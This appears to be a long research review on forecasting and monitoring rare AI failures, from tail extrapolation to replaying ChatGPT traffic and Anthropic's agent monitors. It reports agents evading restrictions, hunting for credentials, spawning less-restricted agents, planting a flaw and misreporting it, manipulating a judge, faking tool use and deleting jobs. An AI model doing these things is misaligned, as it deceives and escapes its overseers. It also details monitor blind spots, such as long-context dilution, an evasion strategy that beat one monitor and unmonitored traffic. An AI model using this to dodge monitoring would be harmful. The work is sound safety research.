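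A prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it is a failure, measures how close the model came to failing. Suppose two models each handle 1,000 test prompts without a failure, but the first model's elicitation probabilities never exceed one in a billion, while the second's reach 5% on a few prompts. The rule of three gives both models the same upper bound of 0.3% on their failure rate, but the second is far more likely to fail when a million prompts arrive. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

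### Extending a line through the highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but this score can take any value, so a straight line fitted to the scores never predicts a probability outside that range. A probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

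The developer then takes the ten highest scores from $m$ test prompts and estimates how rare each one is. The highest counts as a score that one prompt in $m+1$ exceeds, the next as one that two in $m+1$ exceed, and so on. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the method fits the line

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed:

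$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the one-in-a-thousand score is −2 and the one-in-ten-thousand score is −1. The score rises by 1 each time prompts become ten times rarer, and the line continues at that rate.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 (forecast) | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 (forecast) | 69% |

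A test of 10,000 prompts might well contain no failure, yet the forecast is that the worst of a million prompts will usually produce one. The result depends heavily on the slope. If the one-in-ten-thousand prompt had a probability of 1.1% instead of 6.6%, its score would be −1.5, and the forecast for the one-in-a-million prompt would fall from 69% to 19%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of $S$ is almost exactly linear among the highest values. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. They reason by analogy with training, where a model's error falls regularly with more computation. Trying more prompts is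 also a kind of search, so its best result might improve in a similar way. This makes the straight line plausible, but only tests can show whether a particular model's scores follow it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer or a key word from it, choosing these outputs because they could compute the probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 for the last quantity in the table. They also tried a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and forecast from its upper tail.

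| Forecast quantity | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one response contains the answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve did worse because ordinary prompts, which make up most of the sample, largely determine its shape. It also made the more dangerous error more often, underestimating the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

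The line's forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

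In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, while assuming that deployment would be no worse than testing was off by a factor of three. When no test prompt reached 50% but some deployment prompt did, the forecasts were right 75% of the time.

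The third quantity in the table can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A developer who checks only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

### Updating the forecast during deployment

Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for monitoring. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model is to a failure, and the line would show how much longer deployment could continue at low risk. In the worked example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about one prompt in 230,000. If 10,000 such prompts arrived each day, the developer would expect the first prompt at that level within a few weeks.

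New scores can change this forecast a great deal. Suppose that after 100,000 prompts, the one-in-100,000 score estimated from the highest scores is −0.5, where the line had predicted 0. A line through the two latest points would now reach 50% at about one prompt in 5.4 million. Live data also come from the deployment distribution, so nobody has to guess in advance what users will ask. But the forecast still assumes that future prompts will resemble recent ones.

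The developer would have to run the model again on logged prompts, since one response shows only whether that attempt failed. Only the ten highest scores matter, so the developer could stop sampling early on prompts that look safe. An automatic grader would probably have to judge the extra responses, and its false positives would hide very small elicitation probabilities, just as they hide a low failure rate across all traffic.

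### Do the worst inputs continue the pattern?

The method works only if the worst prompts continue the pattern of the less bad ones. In one case, Jones and colleagues found that they mostly do. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One option in every question was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the likelier choice, the average errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve. These prompts all came from one generator that varied the same few characteristics,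 so a small sample probably contained most of the kinds that mattered.

Forecasts from small samples can be far too low on real requests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took 85,601 prompts from real chatbot users that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They then used random samples of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes (numbers of prompts). At the deployment size with the largest error for each model, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models grew.

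This is a severe test, because the sample is only 44 prompts and the figures are for the least favourable deployment size for each model. It also covers only one kind of behaviour in one dataset. Still, it shows that prompts from real users can produce large underestimates even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same pool.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in the forecast of the highest score into three parts:

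$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G$$

This leaves out a remainder that is small for many tail shapes but not for all.

The term $T$ is sampling noise. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-a-thousand score, but there is an 18% chance that fewer than one prompt in 5,000 would exceed it. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning rarities, this noise makes forecasts too high on average. A different way of assigning rarities can remove this bias, but the random error remains even when the true tail is perfectly straight.

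The term $C$ comes from curvature. If scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low. We can't rule out either error from the type of score alone. For one small model, forecasts of the offensive-word score were too low on average with samples of 1,000 prompts and too high with samples of 25,000, although deployment was ten times the sample size in both cases. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores level off near a ceiling, which would make a line through lower scores overshoot, but they could not confirm this in their checks.

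The term $G$ is the most serious for safety. It arises when deployment contains a rare, dangerous type of input that the sample lacks, and it always pushes the forecast too low. If this type makes up a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it is absent from $m$ test inputs but present among $n$ deployment inputs is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\right]$$

If a type of input makes up one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it entirely, though a deployment of a million would include about 10 such inputs on average. The test's ten highest scores would then describe only the other types. Fitting a different curve to those scores would not help, because they contain no information about the missing type.

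A change in traffic makes the problem worse. A sample collected before a jailbreak existed cannot contain it. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any chosen amount at the scores that matter in a large deployment. In their construction, only about two inputs in $n$ come from the new, high-scoring type. If $n$ is one million, a shift monitor would process about half a million inputs, on average, before the first of them appeared.

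### Training a model to fail predictably

If common inputs provide little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot make up for it. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that its rare failures are easier to predict from its common ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a large mock deployment, forecast failures in the mock deployment from the sample, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

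A model's failures could become easier to forecast because they become more likely. In one early experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

One test of forecast training used a language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecast training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a simulated maze with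 rare, trap-filled layouts, forecast training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well.

The results on real toxic prompts were more modest. The first trained models mostly produced strings of asterisks, which made their failures predictable but left them useless. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

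Training on a score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. Before training, 388 leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first word. After training, none did.

The method reduces the missing-type problem only for types the developer can include in the mock deployments. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords, mazes and prompts, but all were of kinds covered in the training. An attack that nobody has thought of would be missing from both the training and the sample.

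### Measuring rare outputs for a given input

Tail forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. The researchers create this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely. They then give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a weight that corrects for the change:

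$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

This is importance weighting again, applied to outputs instead of inputs. The developer can calculate the ratio exactly because both models output the probability of every token, but has no such way to calculate the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

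The researchers also used these estimates to predict the worst results on new prompts, with good accuracy. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, using 30% of the rewordings to predict results on the rest. Nearly every request would have appeared in both groups, so the test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

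Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a model's safety training to create an unsafe version of it. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then push them in the opposite direction until failures become common. From about 1,000 labelled responses at that level, they estimate the failure rate and how quickly it falls as the push weakens, then extrapolate to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about one in 100,000.

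Sampled outputs can also miss some types of failure. In one programming task, the real model's rare failures took forms that never appeared in the failures sampled from the amplified model. Reweighting those samples gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the true rate. Extending the trend gave a much closer estimate, at 131% of the true rate, but in another task it gave only 12%.

Both methods reduce uncertainty about $f(x)$, the probability of failure on a given input, but not about $P(x)$, how often that input will arrive.

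### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Another line of research estimates how often failures occur across a distribution of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small language models produce a particular token when the inputs that lead to it are too rare to find by random sampling. One approach searches for such inputs, then adjusts the estimate to account for the search. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, with probabilities down to one in a billion, the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the model is safe.

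The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid the search by using the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives one in $10^{18}$, which is too small to measure by waiting for the catastrophe. This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

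The most advanced result so far is for networks much simpler than deployed models, with random weights and inputs drawn from a known bell curve. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that calculates such a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. In some cases it estimated probabilities to within 30% when they were 100 times too small to measure well by sampling with similar computing power. The researchers have not yet extended the method to trained networks.

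Such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well in tests but intends to cause harm later. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would probably misjudge occasionally whether it was being tested. Its probability of causing a catastrophe in testing would therefore be tiny but higher than a harmless model's, even if no test ever caught it. The argument fails if the model causes harm only on one particular input that the testers don't know about, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The model might show no near misses on any other input, and its failure rate would be zero on any distribution that leaves out the trigger.

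## What AI developers measure in their own traffic

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can take test inputs from the millions of real ones in its logs. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays logged conversations through a new model before release. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast failure rates, then measured the same rates in live traffic after release, which directly tested how well past inputs predict failures on future ones.

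### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The researchers sample user messages at random from the logs. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. The replay failure rate $r(X\to Y)$ is the share of replies that fail when model $X$ answers conversations from the period when model $Y$ was in use, and $r(X)$ is the failure rate once $X$ is in use. They forecast $r(X)$ as $r(X\to Y)$, where $Y$ is the previous model. Each replay covers a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

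Replay also avoids a problem with ordinary safety tests, where a model may recognize the test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real traffic as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional evaluations as tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in both the replay and live traffic, using a fixed prompt for each category. If the grader makes the same mistakes in both places, the forecast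 can match the rate measured in live traffic while both differ from the true failure rate, and only human labels could correct that.

GPT-5.4 provides the strictest test. OpenAI registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved its replay system and registered new ones on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the team made the final forecasts without knowing them. The analysis of the three earlier models was entirely retrospective.

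### How accurate the replay forecasts were

A developer may only want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the usual test in seven. Replay was wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

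Only four of those 13 changes came from the blind test on GPT-5.4, though replay got all four right. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the usual test nine times, both about what coin tosses would give.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, replay did not beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each failure will stay as common as it was under the previous model. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

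| Category | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Replay was closer than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a forecast for making the observed count improbable. For a rare failure with actual rate $\theta$ and forecast $p$, the penalty beyond that of a perfect forecast is roughly

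$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{p} - \theta + p$$

This formula gives common failures far more weight than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and that counted more heavily than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. If fabricated facts were excluded, replay would have been more accurate on average than the old rates. The formula is suitable for comparing forecasts of common failures, but a developer worried about rare, severe ones would learn little from it.

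Replay did better in categories whose rates had changed more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. If a new model behaves much like the last one, measuring the last one in live traffic takes less work and is about as accurate.

Williams and colleagues made two corrections after seeing the outcomes. They had registered the figure for fabricated facts under GPT-5.2 as 74 per 100,000, a transcription error that made the old-rate forecast look worse than it was. They also fixed a mistake in the forecasts based on the usual test. Replay still scored better than those forecasts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

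### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The inputs are then right by construction, so any gap between the replay and the live rate must come from differences between the replay system and the real product. The whole error splits into two factors:

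$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor is the effect of using old conversations. The second is the effect of the replay system, for example if its tools respond differently from the live ones. The two can cancel out. If using old conversations makes a forecast half as high as it should be and the replay system doubles it, the forecast will be correct.

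The replay system caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference in how the two systems sampled replies, which OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

That factor of 2.5 is a rare measurement of how much a change in inputs affects failure rates. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 ones began, and the change in conversations between the two periods shifted none of the 20 rates by much more than 2.5 times. Some of the shift came from GPT-5.2 rather than from users, because each old conversation also contains that model's earlier replies. The 20 failures included none rarer than about two per 100,000 replies. A failure that depends on a single rare type of input could increase much more, as in the elevenfold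 example in the first section.

### Changes within one model's deployment

OpenAI also tracked the rates from week to week. As the first section reported, rates typically varied more within one deployment than between models, but above the 75th percentile of variation, the changes between models were larger.

The data cannot separate the effects of changes in traffic from those of OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions and other adjustments during each deployment. Small counts also vary by chance. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, and self-harm failures occurred about six times per 100,000 replies, so an average week contained less than one such failure. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually few conversations, which reduces this variation but cannot remove it for the rarer categories.

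If the variation comes mostly from users, forecasts should rely on the most recent conversations, even though that means a smaller sample. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long window and later concluded that a short one might have been better.

### How common a new kind of failure could be

The 20 categories cover only failures that OpenAI already knew about. An automated audit searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Williams and colleagues had worked out in advance how common a new kind could be without the audit detecting it.

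They assumed that the audit notices any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, the risk for each must be at most 0.5%. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is therefore

$$\theta_\star \approx \frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.00286\%$$

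or about one in 35,000. This is nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three would give for a clean sample of the same size, because the audit needs ten examples instead of one and has to cover ten kinds at once. For a service with a billion conversations a week, a new kind of failure could occur about 28,600 times a week and remain below the threshold.

The threshold depends mostly on the assumed number of examples the audit needs to notice a pattern. If it needed 100, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where that behaviour first appeared. Calculator hacking was fairly common and left an obvious trace in the tool log. A subtler failure, such as slightly biased medical advice, might appear hundreds of times without looking like a pattern.

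### Testing with old public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, date the conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024, two to three years before the traffic that OpenAI wanted to predict. This gap makes WildChat a useful test of how inaccurate predictions from an old sample are.

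Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

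Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider comparison, which added GPT-5 and an older model called o3, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Six of their categories concern work with tools or longer tasks, such as misreporting what a tool returned. They report that errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so it probably reflects a different way of averaging. It still makes sense that errors were larger in these six, because the WildChat sample contains very little that resembles an agent at work. About two thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

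Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader in these studies could read. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model's reasoning differs from what it tells the user.

### Failure rates among coding agents

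Replay is harder for agents, which run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. A tool's output depends on the state of other systems at that moment, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, OpenAI gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model that had to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids and close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

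Testing a model on realistic past traffic can still miss its worst behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour round of checks before staff could use the model as an agent, including a replay of a week of real internal coding prompts. The most concerning behaviours emerged only after these checks, during monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons, including that many of the worst behaviours are rare and that its automated tests struggle to imitate very long sessions.

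Both companies therefore also monitor their agents in use. IT Brief UK reports on OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) identifies the grader. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains the monitoring that produced the rates in the Mythos Preview system card.

| | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic |
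|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of a task) over five months | Completions (single stretches of model output) in monitored internal traffic |
| Grader | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Human review | Safety and security teams reviewed about 1,000 moderate-severity conversations | Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week |
| What counted as a failure | Actions that conflict with the user's intent or company policy | Evading restrictions, dishonesty, unauthorized data transfer and similar acts |
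| Result | No real conversation at the highest severity | Under 100 per million for evading restrictions, under 2 per million for clear dishonesty |

**OpenAI.** If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 trajectories. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents, so this ratio isn't a failure rate. The highest severity level covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. With no such case in 20 million trajectories, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 per million, provided that the trajectories were independent and the monitor caught every case. The bound would double if the monitor caught only half the cases, and there would be no bound if a scheming model could hide its intentions from the monitor altogether.

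According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately, and found others they had not reported. This is good evidence that it catches failures people notice, but much weaker evidence that it catches failures they overlook.

Anthropic's system card reports that agents tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. For example, agents that lacked the credentials for a service sometimes searched for them, and during a bug that blocked most commands, agents sometimes used a permitted command to run arbitrary code. Agents also started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, again in less than 0.01% of completions.

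Clear dishonesty occurred in less than 0.0002% of completions. For example, when asked to find security flaws, earlier versions of the model sometimes inserted a flaw into a test copy of the software and reported it as an existing one. Monitoring found no clear case of this kind in the final version. Unauthorized data transfer also occurred in less than 0.0002% of completions, mostly through sharing confidential material with colleagues on web pages that outsiders could open. In fewer than ten cases, an earlier version tried to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its work.

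These figures can't be compared directly because they use different units. The 0.01% ceiling is per completion, OpenAI's ChatGPT rates are per reply, and its agent figures are per trajectory. An agent's task can take many completions. If a task takes 100, a ceiling of 0.01% per completion would allow up to 1% of tasks to include an attempt to get around restrictions.

### From a flag to a published rate

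Anthropic's ceilings describe the failures that its monitoring found, and a failure had to pass through several stages to be found. Anthropic reports that its monitor that reads both prompts and completions flagged about 1% of internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags as likely false alarms. For every million items graded, about 10,000 were flagged and about 500 remained after the second stage. A program then summarized the remaining items so that researchers could choose which to read.

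Anthropic tested the first stage on sessions that contained known misbehaviour, with these results for the version in use in April 2026.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| A difficult public benchmark | 87% |
| The same benchmark, with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case | 63% |
| The same benchmark, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and another 200,000 after | 32% |
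| The best attack strategy that a human tester devised | about 0% |

The tester came from METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic notes that the long-text result of 32% is less relevant to its system, which runs the monitor many times during a session. The last row matters more for a model trying to avoid detection, though Anthropic did not find that its models could name the monitor's main weaknesses when asked.

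Tests of the second stage were much smaller. Anthropic hid five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this route. Anthropic thinks the second stage put too much emphasis on other kinds of danger.

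By August the filter had become stricter. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report from that month, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discards most of the true alarms. Researchers who can read only 50 trajectories a week need such a filter. A drop in confirmed failures can therefore come from a change in the filter rather than in the model.

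### Traffic outside the monitor

All these rates describe the traffic that a company logged and chose to examine. OpenAI's study left out:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, apart from the separate experiment on imitated tools
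- conversations with attached files

Williams and colleagues state that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. The missing traffic probably differs in ways that matter for safety. A person who wants help with a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or refuse data sharing, and companies that use the API write their own instructions for the model.

If $s$ is the monitored share of traffic, and $\theta_m$ and $\theta_u$ are the failure rates in the monitored and unmonitored parts, the overall rate is

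$$\theta = s\,\theta_m + (1-s)\,\theta_u$$

Reviewing more monitored conversations improves only the estimate of $\theta_m$, the failure rate in monitored traffic. Suppose a developer monitors 95% of its traffic and establishes a failure rate of one per million there. If the failure rate in the other 5% is one per thousand, the overall rate is about 51 per million, and 98% of the failures are in the unmonitored traffic. With no information about that traffic, the developer can't rule out an overall rate of 5%.

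A logged conversation may never be examined. In April 2026, one Anthropic monitor graded all output with extended reasoning from the company's most common coding tools, but only 5% of other output that had extended reasoning and signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also read prompts, covered everything the first had flagged, a quarter of the actions from the common tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. A 0.2% sample has a 98% chance of containing none of ten separate failures. An early action in a long session is more likely to be seen, because it reappears in the prompts for later actions, any of which the monitor may read.

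One incident in the August report happened outside this system. As thezvi recounts it, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let those agents skip permission checks. Staff discovered them because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic wrote at the time that its monitoring still did not cover all employees. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents.

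A company that has stored transcripts without examining them can still search them later. Anthropic did this after its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. It searched old transcripts for web addresses and similar signs, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

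### Eleven months of unlogged flags

Anthropic also had to search old transcripts after a more serious gap in its monitoring of biological risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the case, which appears in the company's August 2026 risk report. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run classifiers that block answers likely to help someone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. They produced around 133 million exchanges.

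The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages, so no flag reached a reviewer. For eleven months the count of flags from these platforms was zero, as it would have been if no contractor had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic could have detected the fault by regularly sending a message that the classifier should flag and checking that the flag arrived.

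The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later use Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message a person had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had content that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

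The review covered every message, so it has no sampling error, and its value depends almost entirely on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognizes a dangerous request. If Sonnet 5 catches 90% of dangerous conversations, it would have had a 10% chance of missing a single one, regardless of how many harmless messages surrounded it. The review looked for harmful content in what people wrote, so it could have missed a conversation in which each question seemed innocent but the model's answers were dangerous.

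The red-teaming transcripts leave another gap. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have found work with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Their requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read a random sample of 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, leaving 348 unread. They found no bad ones, but that result is consistent with up to about 35 bad transcripts among the 378.

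Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it writes that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic has now revised that report's assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

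## Whether monitoring warns before a catastrophic failure

A developer who can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough may still expect monitoring to give warning before one happens. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Some sign of trouble appears before the catastrophe.
2. The monitor covers the place where the sign appears and can recognize it.
3. The alarm comes before the harm.
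4. Someone can still prevent the harm, and does.

The argument works only if all four conditions hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding when the ones before it hold, monitoring prevents about 66% of catastrophes.

### How many failures come before an alarm

A failure with a probability of one in ten million per use happens about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily uses. The first one comes after 14 minutes on average. Because most single flags are false, a developer will usually want several confirmed failures before acting, and waiting for $k$ of them means that at least $k$ failures happen first.

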